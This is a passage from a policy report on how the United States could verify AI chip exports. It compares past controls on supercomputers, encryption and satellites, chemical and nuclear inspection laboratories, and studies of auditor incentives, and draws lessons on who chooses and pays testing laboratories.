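Even a successful visit showed little about how the owner used a computer. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a user could easily hide what the computer was used for, and that finding out would require experts with access to its internal data. Some licences allowed inspections of usage logs, visits at short notice or remote monitoring. By 1998 the Commerce Department no longer reviewed logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. It considered these safeguards the exporter's responsibility.

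GAO's later report *Export Controls* (2004) covered all goods with both civilian and military uses. From 2000 to 2002, the department checked 428 of the 7,680 licences it had approved for countries of concern, or about 6 per cent. Its agents rated 62 of the checks favourable without seeing the goods. Only 5 of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of the licence conditions they were supposed to follow. Over three-quarters of the agents who answered GAO's survey had no training in electronics, although most found computers fairly easy to check. Department officials said that no completed enforcement case had begun with a visit.

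These figures are a reason to do as much checking as possible before goods leave the United States. They are old, though, and a rate of 6 per cent could deter some buyers if officials chose the cases well.

### A new formula in 2006

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The United States had agreed on the change with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors perform quickly for video and sound, so it overstated those processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

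The new formula counts only operations on 64-bit numbers and multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and by 0.3 for others. The limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, so a vector computer reached it at a peak of about 0.83 trillion operations per second and other computers reached it at 2.5 trillion.

Officials had derived the weights from the measured performance of real computers on a range of applications. Exporters could then apply the formula to datasheet figures without further measurements. This is cheaper than testing every shipment, but it relies on accurate datasheets and treats all computers of one kind as equally efficient.

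Because AI models run mostly on short numbers, TPP counts them, unlike the 2006 formula. The 2006 limit is also out of date. A single H200 performs 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which would score at least 20 by the 2006 formula, about 27 times the limit for a whole computer.

Officials had also considered including memory and interconnect bandwidth in the formula, but they decided that the alternatives to MTOPS would be hard to define or would require more of the makers' confidential data. The January 2026 rule includes both quantities, and some of those difficulties remain.

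### Encryption: a questionnaire and a 30-day wait

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. US companies may export many encryption products under licence exception ENC, which lets them ship without individual licences if they meet its conditions. For the more sensitive products, the exporter must first send a description to BIS and wait 30 days.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's questionnaire, *Supplement No. 6 to Part 742*, requires the company to list every encryption algorithm and key length, explain how the product creates and manages keys, name any components from other suppliers, and explain what stops users from modifying the encryption. If the company has invented its own algorithm, it must also supply the source code.

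Reviewers at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and at the National Security Agency's headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, read the answers. In older guidance, BIS told companies to include enough information for it to "verify the encryption functionality" of the product. BIS meant verification from documents, and the exporter did not have to send in a working product or hire a laboratory.

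If the Bureau of Industry and Security raises no objection within 30 days, the company may start exporting. Officials can pause the 30-day count while they wait for more information. They can also ask further questions after the 30 days, and a company that does not answer within 14 days may lose the right to use the exception for that product. For some products, companies must report their sales twice a year. Companies need a new review if they change the encryption, but not for ordinary patches.

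One review can cover every later sale, because all copies of a program are normally the same. It is in effect a type test done on paper. A company could describe one product and sell another, but researchers and competitors can examine many of these products once they are on sale, so a false description carries some risk of exposure.

Over time, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a waiting period for fewer products. Its *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) dropped the 30-day wait for most mass-market encryption products. Companies could export these products after registering online, but had to report each year how they had classified them.

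Two parts of this system would be useful for AI chips. BIS could ask chip makers what stops a customer from switching on inactive units or raising the clock speed, a question the January rule omits. It could also base the depth of review on the risk, with a detailed review for the MI325X, which is just under the TPP limit, and a simpler one for the H200. Copying the exemption for patches would be dangerous, because a firmware update can raise a chip's maximum clock speed.

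### Satellites: monitors at the launch site

In the 1990s American companies sent communications satellites to China for launch on Chinese rockets. The main risk was that the companies' engineers might give their hosts technical advice. Space rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, so advice on a failed launch could help China build better missiles.

Chinese launches failed in 1992, 1995 and 1996. Engineers from two American satellite makers, Hughes and Loral, helped analyse failures, and the US government accused the companies of giving China technical help without permission. The Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, lists settlements of $13 million by Lockheed Martin in 2000, $20 million by Loral in 2002, and $32 million by Hughes and Boeing in early 2003. China reported 28 successful launches in a row after the failures, but this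 does not show how much of the improvement came from American advice.

President Clinton moved the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department to the Commerce Department in 1996, according to a statement in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 105-850*. Congress moved it back effective March 1999. The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 105-261* also ordered the Defense Department to monitor "all aspects of the launch" whenever an American satellite is launched from a foreign country under licence. The exporter reimburses the full cost of the monitoring.

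The monitors' work starts long before launch day and, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), covers technical discussions, the design and repair of satellites, and their preparation for launch. A monitor can therefore hear a conversation as it happens and stop an engineer from answering a question, an exchange that inspecting the satellite would not reveal. The exporter must arrange the monitoring in advance and name the Defense Department official with whom it did so.

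Congress also tried to protect the monitors' budget. *Public Law 106-65* requires companies to pay the estimated cost of monitoring before each fiscal year begins, and requires the Defense Department to fund the work well enough to avoid staff shortages. The companies do not hire the monitors, but they did hire the private guards who protected satellites awaiting launch in China. Only one security firm had bid for that work, and both the satellite companies and Defense Department monitors sharply criticised its staff.

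It is difficult to judge how well the stricter system works in China, because American satellites almost stopped flying on Chinese rockets after 1999.

### Who checked, and when

| Control | Who checked | What they could see | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Commerce Department officials | The computer in place, its serial number and its surroundings | After delivery |
| Encryption | BIS and reviewers at Fort Meade | The maker's answers, and source code in some cases | Before a product's first export |
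| Satellites | Defense Department monitors | Technical meetings, launch preparations and the launch | Throughout the project |
| AI chips | A laboratory that the exporter chooses | A sample of chips | Before each shipment |

Officials' access depended most on when they checked. An encryption company that wants to start selling has a strong incentive to answer BIS's questions, and a satellite company can't launch without monitors. Once a supercomputer was in China, the exporter had its money and officials needed a foreign government's permission to check it. BIS is therefore right to test chips before shipment. Later visits are still needed, because the two diverted computers that the Commerce Department identified would have passed any performance test.

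The satellite model could also fill a gap in the January rule, which does not require an official to be present when the laboratory tests the chips. A government inspector could watch the laboratory draw its sample, record any failures and seal the boxes. Even if the laboratory tested every chip in a large shipment, the inspector's time would cost very little compared with the import duty.

Making the exporter pay for the inspector might be harder. Congress expressly authorised the Defense Department to recover its costs from satellite companies, but the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees in connection with licence applications. BIS would probably need similar authority from Congress, or would have to pay the inspector from its own budget.

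## How do nuclear and chemical inspectors use independent laboratories?

The United States could use its own laws to check exporters of supercomputers and satellites. Inspectors who enforce the chemical and nuclear weapons treaties work between governments that suspect each other of lying, so a single laboratory's result isn't enough. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, divides each sample, adds disguised control samples and sends everything to at least two laboratories that regularly pass its tests. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, counts and seals nuclear material, measures randomly chosen items and has laboratories analyse small samples from a few of them. BIS could copy several of these methods for AI chips without a treaty.

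### How a laboratory qualifies for chemical weapons work

Any laboratory in a country that has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention can apply for designation, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. It needs accreditation, usually to ISO/IEC 17025, the standard the CPSC requires for toy testing. It must also pass proficiency tests, in which all participants receive the same samples and must identify the chemicals that the organisers added.

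According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), a laboratory seeking designation must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests and earned three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent ones. Once designated, it must normally take a test every calendar year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

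The 58th test ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and used seven chemicals. The OPCW (2026) graded 25 laboratories:

| Grade | Chemicals identified with sufficient evidence | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| A | all seven | 12 |
| B | six | 8 |
| C | more than half, but fewer than six | 3 |
| D | fewer than half | 2 |

Most of the lost marks were for weak evidence. Out of 175 possible findings, the laboratories reported 170 but supplied sufficient data for only 147. A Hungarian military laboratory identified all seven chemicals correctly but got a D because its data did not adequately support any of the identifications. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing before it can take the next test.

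Member countries' laboratories also help run the tests. A South Korean laboratory prepared the samples for the 58th test, and a Spanish one reviewed the answers. Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons* reports that in an earlier round, a Chinese military laboratory evaluated the results of 22 participants, including the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States.

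In March 2026 the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries for environmental samples such as soil. It designates laboratories separately for blood and other biomedical samples. Four of the 29 were under suspension, probably laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones on the list with a C or D since 2024. The active laboratories include two in China, two in Russia, two in the United States and one in Iran, and many belong to armed forces or defence ministries. The OPCW therefore doesn't depend on any one laboratory being neutral, but it does need each to be competent, and it publishes their grades by name. BIS has not published a list of the laboratories that test AI chips or any results.

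### Divided samples and disguised controls

When inspectors take a sample at a chemical site, they divide it into eight parts, according to an OPCW description of the procedure. They give one part to the inspected country, analyse two on site and keep five in case they need outside laboratories. The country can analyse its part, so it can challenge a result it considers false.

When the OPCW sends samples to outside laboratories, its rules allow staff to add blanks, which contain none of the target chemicals, and spiked blanks, to which they have added known chemicals. Staff label the containers so that the laboratories can't tell which hold real samples. A laboratory that reports a nerve agent in a blank has contaminated its equipment or made a mistake, and one that finds nothing in a spiked blank can't be trusted when it finds nothing in a real sample. Up to three laboratories analyse each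 set at the same time. If their results differ, the rules call for further analysis. The OPCW keeps a reference sample if there is enough material.

The proficiency tests use the same arrangement. Atas's slides from a Turkish designated laboratory show that each participant receives a sample, a blank and a control, and that laboratories combine different kinds of spectrometry to make an identification reliable.

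### The Salisbury samples

On 4 March 2018 a toxic chemical poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in the English city of Salisbury. Britain identified the chemical as a nerve agent, blamed Russia and asked the OPCW to check the identification.

OPCW experts collected environmental samples from the sites and took blood from all three victims. They sealed the samples and brought them to the OPCW laboratory on 23 March, according to the OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018). Staff divided the samples in front of a British expert and gave Britain one part of each. Two designated laboratories then analysed the environmental samples, and two others analysed the biomedical ones. The OPCW did not tell member governments which laboratories it had chosen.

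The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), published on 12 April, added that the chemical was very pure. It did not name a culprit, which was not part of the OPCW's task.

Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then cited a laboratory report dated 27 March and said the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent, according to RFE/RL. He said that NATO countries had held BZ and that Russia had never developed it. The OPCW's director-general replied that a chemical used to make BZ had been in a control sample that the OPCW's own laboratory prepared. Both laboratories that received the control had reported the chemical, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018).

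The control therefore worked as a test of the laboratories, but it also gave Russia material for a false claim. The OPCW doesn't give member governments the laboratories' full reports, because these could reveal who did the work, so outsiders had to take its word about what the control contained. A sealed description, deposited with several governments before the analysis, would have let the OPCW prove its account. The secrecy also seems to have failed in part, since Lavrov quoted a document he should not have had. Britain's representative suggested Russia might have hacked the laboratories, according to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*.

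A later case shows how two competent laboratories can differ. In 2025 Ukraine gave the OPCW seven samples from a position near the front line, including two gas grenades. Because the inspectors had not collected the samples themselves, they checked Ukraine's seals, custody records and videos, and interviewed witnesses. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), both laboratories that tested the samples found the riot-control agent CS in one grenade and its breakdown products in the other. Only one reported traces of CS in a comparison soil sample that Ukraine had taken about 15 metres away. The disagreement was over very low concentrations and did not affect the main finding. With only one laboratory's results, the OPCW would not have known that the trace result was less certain.

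As in Salisbury, the laboratories could identify the chemical but not who used it. In November 2026, Britain was still asking for an OPCW investigation of who was responsible, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

### Counting, sealing and sampling nuclear material

Chemical inspectors often investigate a single incident, but the IAEA regularly checks declared stocks of uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons, which is closer to checking chip shipments. The plant operator gives the inspectors a list of every container and its contents. The inspectors count the containers, compare the labels with the list, and measure a random sample with portable instruments.

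For a few items, inspectors take a small amount of material for destructive analysis, which uses up the sample but is much more precise than nondestructive measurement. The IAEA has its own laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, and a network of approved laboratories in member countries. It gives environmental samples code numbers so that the outside laboratories don't know where the samples came from.

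The IAEA has settled how much missing material matters, a question that BIS leaves open for chips. It uses a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first nuclear bomb, which is 8 kilograms for plutonium. It has also traditionally worked with three target probabilities of detecting such a loss: 90 per cent (high), 50 per cent (medium) and 20 per cent (low). Suppose a store has 200 cans with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each, and someone has emptied four of them. The approximation used earlier for chips gives these sample sizes:

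| Target probability of detection | Cans to measure | Share of the store |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88 | 44% |
| 50% | 32 | 16% |
| 20% | 11 | 6% |

A target of 20 per cent sounds weak, but for a government, being caught even once could have severe consequences.

A thief could also take 40 grams from every can and replace it with something else. A quick measurement might miss the 2 per cent change, but destructive analysis of plutonium is typically accurate to a few tenths of a per cent, so a handful of samples would reveal it.

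Seals save inspectors from measuring everything again. For decades the IAEA's standard seal was a small metal cap closed over a wire. Technicians recorded the random scratches inside each cap before issuing it and compared them after an inspector brought it back, so a forger would have had to copy the scratches too. Some newer seals use a loop of optical fibre and electronics that record when someone opens it. A seal can't keep anyone out, and a skilled attacker may defeat a poor one. Researchers at Los Alamos showed that they could open and reclose many commercial types without leaving obvious signs, often within minutes, so numbered seals on boxes of chips would also need independent testing.

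### How large the errors can be

The IAEA usually sets its statistical tests so that false alarms occur at most 5 per cent of the time. It also publishes the measurement uncertainty it expects when a plant adds up the nuclear material that entered, left and remained. The figure is about 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment and 1 per cent for plutonium at reprocessing plants, which extract it from used fuel.

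At a plant that separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an uncertainty of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the annual calculation alone would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if the loss reached about 260 kilograms. Inspectors therefore add cameras, seals, more frequent calculations and continuous monitoring of the process. AMD's MI325X presents a small version of this problem because it is so close to its TPP limit, and a second kind of evidence helps more than repeating the same measurement.

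Laboratory analysis can expose a false declaration even when the inspected government controls the site. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Americium slowly builds up in aging plutonium, and the americium in the inspectors' samples indicated several separations over several years. The IAEA asked to inspect two more sites. North Korea refused and announced in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

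However, laboratories can't test material that nobody gives them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA was inspecting Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in other buildings. A chip test that exporters must request has the same weakness, because smugglers can ship chips without requesting it.

### Confirming one fact about a secret object

Nuclear warheads are the extreme case of an object that inspectors must check but aren't allowed to see. A treaty to dismantle warheads would need proof that the object in a closed container was a warhead and not a dummy. Radiation measurements could provide that proof, but detailed ones could also reveal the warhead's materials and design.

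An information barrier solves this by putting a computer between the detector and the inspector. The computer analyses the radiation, compares the result with an agreed threshold, turns on a green or red light and then erases the data. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment for plutonium from dismantled weapons. Inspectors would learn only whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether its mass exceeded an agreed amount.

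In 2000 American scientists at Los Alamos showed Russian officials a system that checked six such properties, including the plutonium's age and symmetry. Scientists at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, built another system and showed it to American visitors in 2009. Britain and Norway began developing a barrier together in 2007 and rehearsed an inspection with a mock weapon. These projects showed that the method was technically feasible, but no treaty has yet put it into routine use on warheads.

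The main difficulty is that both sides must trust the box. The warhead's owner worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that it will show a green light whatever it measures. The two sides can design the box together from simple parts, test it on known material and build several copies. The owner won't let the inspector take away a box that has measured a warhead, so the inspector randomly chooses some copies to use and others to take home and dismantle. If the owner has tampered with five of ten boxes, an inspector who takes three home has about one chance in twelve of missing every altered box.

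In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. The owner preloads radiation detectors with the inverse of the pattern a genuine warhead would produce. When neutrons pass through a matching object, the two patterns add up to an even total that reveals nothing about the design. A fake leaves an uneven pattern. Researchers later tested the idea on arrangements of metal cubes.

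Chemical inspectors face a milder form of the problem, since a company's products may be trade secrets. At a commercial plant, they can run their instrument in a "blinded" mode that displays only chemicals relevant to the treaty.

### A laboratory with a chipmaker's secrets

A chip laboratory wouldn't need a barrier for speed tests, because anyone who buys an H200 can run them. The secrets are in the engineering files, the firmware and the settings of the fuses, which are the evidence a laboratory would need to establish a maximum. For the MI325X, three yes-or-no answers would be enough:

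- Does the chip have no more than 304 active compute units?
- Do permanent fuses, rather than firmware, disable the other 16?
- Does the signed firmware limit the clock to 2,100 MHz or less?

Three positive answers, together with the known number of operations per cycle, would mean that the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 20,919 or less under its current firmware. A program that AMD and the laboratory had both inspected could read the files and output only the answers. The laboratory would still have to confirm that the files described the chips it was testing, for example by using the same program to read the fuses of chips it had selected.

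The United States may not need a barrier this elaborate. BIS has legal power over American companies and could demand the files itself, under the confidentiality rules that already protect licence applications. A barrier would be more useful if the laboratory also worked for the chipmaker's competitors, or if a Chinese buyer wanted to know whether a chip had hidden functions, since Nvidia would be very unlikely to give a Chinese laboratory its design. But it is much harder to define a threshold for detecting a backdoor than for the mass of plutonium in a can.

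Even without such a device, the laboratory could limit what its staff learn. Engineers could read the files on the chipmaker's premises and take away only their conclusions, and the laboratory could avoid assigning them to work for rival companies. The certificate would then rest on evidence that outsiders can't examine. The OPCW's findings after Salisbury also rested on such evidence, but they were supported by results from several laboratories.

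### What BIS could copy

Proficiency tests would be the easiest practice to copy. BIS, or a government laboratory working for it, could send every candidate the same set of chips and ask them to identify each one. The set might include an ordinary H200, an H100 carrying an H200's label and an H200 with a low power cap. A laboratory that skipped the memory test could miss the false label. The power-capped chip would test whether the laboratory checks its settings before trusting a slow result. BIS could also grade the evidence, as the OPCW does, so that a laboratory that copied the correct TPP from the datasheet would get no credit.

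Government inspectors could keep using disguised controls after a laboratory qualified. An inspector could slip a mislabelled chip into a sample, and a laboratory that tested nothing would certify it. If a laboratory secretly tested only half of its chips, five such controls over a year would have about a 97 per cent chance of catching it. The inspector would need to seal a record of each control's serial number beforehand, so that nobody could mistake the chip for fraud by the exporter or ship it to China.

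Splitting a sample also has an equivalent for chips, which is slightly better because testing doesn't use the chips up. Two laboratories could test the same chips one after the other, and BIS could keep a few as a reference in case of a dispute. The laboratories' results should agree closely if they use the same settings.

### Where the comparison fails

Agreement between two chip laboratories would be weaker evidence than agreement between two chemical laboratories. Chemists can identify a substance with different techniques and instruments from different makers, but both chip laboratories would probably use Nvidia's driver and libraries. They could therefore make the same mistake, such as using the slower of the H800's two sets of matrix instructions. Requiring two unrelated methods, such as a speed test and a count of the blocks on the silicon, would be more useful than requiring two laboratories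 to run the same method.

Chips also differ from chemical and nuclear samples because their behaviour depends on software, which can be updated after testing or written to detect a test and respond differently. Seals on a shipment of chips would prove only that the hardware was the same.

Chemical and nuclear laboratories mostly test whether something is present, such as CS in a grenade or the declared plutonium in a can, and a good measurement can settle that. A chip laboratory instead has to show that the chip is not capable of higher performance, and running a program successfully cannot show that.

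Countries that joined the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed in advance to admit inspectors, and they can dispute the results in a council. The January 2026 rule is a condition the United States places on its own exporters, without a treaty. It gives American officials no right to visit a data centre in China, and the Chinese buyer has no right to receive part of the sample, observe the test or appeal the result. Beijing therefore has little reason to accept the certificate as evidence.

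Within the United States, however, BIS has powers that the OPCW lacks. It can refuse a licence, penalise an exporter for a false statement and drop a laboratory without asking any other government. It could require proficiency tests and disguised controls by amending its own rule, whereas the OPCW's member countries had to agree on its rules.

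## Does it matter who chooses and pays the laboratory?

It probably does. In the best experiment on the question, researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of factories in India, and false reports that a factory met pollution limits fell by about 80 per cent. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, much as the Indian factories did before the change. The comparison is imperfect because a large American laboratory has more to lose than a small Indian audit firm, and nearly all H200s would pass an honest test.

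### What a strict laboratory could lose

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) forbids the laboratory to have a share in the sale, but testing fees can also influence the laboratory. An exporter whose shipment fails may send the next one to a different laboratory. Few companies sell chips that qualify for the test, so a laboratory could lose most of its chip work if one large customer left. Even if the exporter never offers a bribe or complains, a laboratory that wants to keep the work can test fewer chips, accept the maker's figure for the highest clock speed, or repeat a failed test until the chip passes.

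A simple calculation shows when leniency pays. Let V be the value of the exporter's business to the laboratory, R the value of all its other business, and p the chance that BIS discovers a false certificate. Suppose a strict laboratory always loses the exporter, while a lenient one loses all its business if BIS catches it. Leniency then pays if

p × (V + R) < V, or p < V / (V + R).

Suppose an exporter's business is worth $2 million to a laboratory and the laboratory's other business is worth $98 million. If the laboratory would lose the exporter by failing a chip, and lose all its business if it were caught being lenient, leniency is profitable only when the chance of discovery is below 2 per cent. If the laboratory has no other business, leniency is profitable unless discovery is certain. The calculation leaves out fines and professional honesty, and few exporters would drop a laboratory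 over one failed chip. It still suggests that a small laboratory set up to test export-controlled chips would be under more pressure than a large one with many kinds of customer.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and boiler gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. As safeguards, the state required auditors to have technical qualifications and renew their certificates every two years, barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could revoke their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping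 measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They divided 473 plants at random into two groups and left the old system in place for 240 of them. For the other 233, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
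- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. The auditors were evidently inventing figures that met the limit without looking suspiciously low.

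Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported that a plant met the limit in about 29 per cent of readings. Under the new system, this fell to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come merely from better firms joining the experiment. Plants also cut their emissions by 28 per cent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research network that includes the four economists. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction.

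The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though they have some evidence on two of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate, even at plants under the old system. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor with a higher fee and no checks could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately, and one that faced checks but still needed plants to rehire it would have a reason to be lenient.

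In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed cost.

The lesson for AI chips depends on how often the goods fail the test. More than 40 per cent of the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat were over the limit, so an auditor who invented passing results was soon wrong. A shipment of H200s straight from Nvidia will almost certainly contain H200s. A laboratory that signed certificates without testing would nearly always be right, and retesting the same chips would not expose it. Testers may therefore be more tempted to skip the work for chips than for pollution, even though each skipped test does less harm.

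### Inspectors hired by governments

Customs inspection provides evidence from a much larger market. In preshipment inspection, an importing country hires an independent company to inspect goods in the exporting country and check their price (Rome 2015, *The Background Requirements and Future of the GATT WTO Preshipment Inspection Agreement*). Developing countries have mainly used it against importers who understate the value of their goods to pay less duty, sometimes with the help of corrupt customs officers. By the end of 2000, 50 countries had tried it.

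The World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Preshipment Inspection protects exporters from abuses by these inspectors. Governments that use them must treat exporters equally, protect business secrets, prevent unreasonable delays and guard against conflicts of interest. Exporters can take disputes to an independent review panel. According to the World Bank's 2001 note *Increasing the effectiveness of preshipment inspection services*, none had done so by then, perhaps because they feared damaging commercial relationships. The agreement covers only inspections ordered by the importing country, so it doesn't apply to an American test of chips bound for China.

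On average, the inspections seem to have worked. *Integrity for Hire* (Yang 2008) compared countries' customs revenue before and after they hired inspectors, using data from 1980 to 2000. Import duty collections rose by 15 to 30 per cent in the first five years, and the gains were 2.6 times the cost. Other tax revenue hardly changed, so a general reform or an economic boom is less likely to explain the rise. In most of these programmes the importing government paid the inspector, usually about 1 per cent of the value of the goods. The inspector therefore worked for the government that wanted the truth, unlike the chip laboratory, which works for the company it inspects.

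A second study of the same kind of inspection, *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang, 2008), shows that importers can avoid inspection when it covers only some goods. Around 1990 the Philippines required inspection only for imports from nine places in Asia, and exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers split their goods into smaller shipments to stay under that threshold. In 1990 the government lowered it to $2,500 and then to $500. The study used imports from all other countries, which needed no inspection, as a comparison.

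Shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points as a share of imports from the nine places, relative to the comparison group. Over the same period, the share going to export processing zones, where manufacturers could import materials without duty or inspection, rose by 2.7 points. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same. He estimated that the government gained $24.6 million from the change and lost $61.4 million through extra inspection fees and uncollected duty on goods that now entered through the zones.

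Importers moved the most goods to new routes when tariffs and import volumes were high. Yang attributes this to the fixed cost of a new route, such as setting up a company in an export processing zone, which importers will pay only if the route saves them enough duty. Sellers of AI chips face a similar choice. The tariff on a large shipment of H200s would cover the cost of many front companies. Stricter testing would not close the routes that avoid the laboratory. However, smuggling chips is riskier than using an export processing zone, so fewer sellers are likely to switch.

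The Philippine result doesn't contradict Yang's average for all countries, because the programme then covered less than half of the country's imports, while most other countries' programmes left importers fewer ways to avoid inspection. The Philippines extended inspection to nearly all imports in March 1992.

### Three countries with different results

*Tariff Evasion and Customs Corruption* (Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga, 2006) compared three countries that hired private inspectors. Understatement of import values fell in the Philippines but rose in Argentina and Indonesia. The paper's theoretical model allows for either result, because hiring an inspector gives the government more information but also changes what importers and customs officers can gain by colluding. Officers might, for example, check less carefully because somebody else has already looked.

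The difference between Argentina and the Philippines may come from who chose the inspector. By 1999 Argentina let importers choose among six companies, while the Philippines used only one. The World Bank warned that importers with several companies to choose from "may threaten to switch" if an inspector doesn't value their goods low enough. The chip rule creates a similar risk of pressure on laboratories.

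Indonesia doesn't fit this explanation, because its government had hired a single Swiss company, SGS, to start its programme. The Indonesian result is also the least certain of the three. *Tariff evasion and customs corruption* (Cadot, Ansón and Olarreaga, 2003), an earlier version of the study, found no significant effect there. The three countries differed in many other ways, so comparing them gives much weaker evidence on the choice of inspector than the experiment in Gujarat does.

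A failed chip test would also be of little use if BIS never heard of it or did nothing about it. The World Bank reported that customs services had often disregarded pre-shipment inspectors' findings. In a randomised trial in Madagascar, Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that better information helped to reduce customs fraud, but that corruption appeared to weaken the effect.

### When the seller pays and the government supervises

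The United States already has a programme in which companies choose and pay a laboratory but the government issues the certificate. It tests cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data, against the federal security standard FIPS 140. Federal agencies that use encryption to protect sensitive information must generally buy validated modules. The laboratory, which must be accredited by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests the module against detailed published requirements. It sends its report to reviewers at NIST and their Canadian partners, who question the laboratory and decide whether to issue the certificate. A laboratory may not test a module that it helped to design.

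Laboratories paid by vendors can find faults under these conditions. In the programme's early years, NIST reported that the laboratories had found security flaws in nearly half of 164 modules. Vendors could then correct the flaws before validation. The requirements also make it harder for a laboratory to favour its customer, because a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind each result.

The main drawback is delay. In recent years modules have often waited more than a year for a reviewer, and NIST began issuing some interim certificates after a shorter review. Waits that long would be unworkable for individual shipments of AI chips, which lose value quickly. BIS could instead review a laboratory's method once for each chip model and then spot-check its reports on shipments.

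FIPS certificates also expire. NIST set September 2026 as the date when it would move certificates under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to a historical list. Agencies may keep using those modules in existing systems, but new purchases should meet FIPS 140-3. Each certificate names the module version the laboratory tested, so a vendor that changes the relevant code may need another review. The chip rule doesn't require the certificate to name the firmware version.

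Common Criteria is an international system for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and firewalls. The vendor again pays a licensed laboratory, and a government body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. More than 30 countries recognise one another's certificates, at least for the less demanding evaluations, so vendors have many laboratories to choose from. The late Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that vendors would look for the most lenient one.

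In 2008 Anderson, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch showed that a criminal could tap card data inside two widely used British payment terminals with little more than a paper clip. The banking industry had described one of the terminals as evaluated under Common Criteria, but the government body that issued British certificates had never certified it. The public couldn't read the laboratory's report. This case is closer to the chip rule than FIPS 140 is, since the rule also relies on the word of a laboratory that the seller's side selected.

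Supervision doesn't help when every laboratory overlooks the same weakness. In 2024 the security company NinjaLab described a flaw in Infineon's security chips that could let an attacker copy a secret key. By its count, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels of Common Criteria. The laboratories may have been honest, but they evidently had not looked for that weakness, just as a speed test does not check for inactive computing units.

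The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has concentrated on who owns the laboratories. Companies must have most radio equipment tested by a laboratory before selling it in the United States, and laboratories in China do much of this testing. In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop recognising laboratories in which a foreign adversary or a company on certain national-security lists holds 10 per cent or more. That September it moved to withdraw recognition from seven laboratories with ties to the Chinese government, and it took further action in 2026.

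The chip rule bars laboratories under Chinese control but sets no ownership percentage, so a large Chinese minority stake might be allowed. A fixed threshold like the FCC's would be easier to apply. Neither ownership rule deals with commercial pressure, because a wholly American laboratory can depend just as heavily on an American chip company for business.
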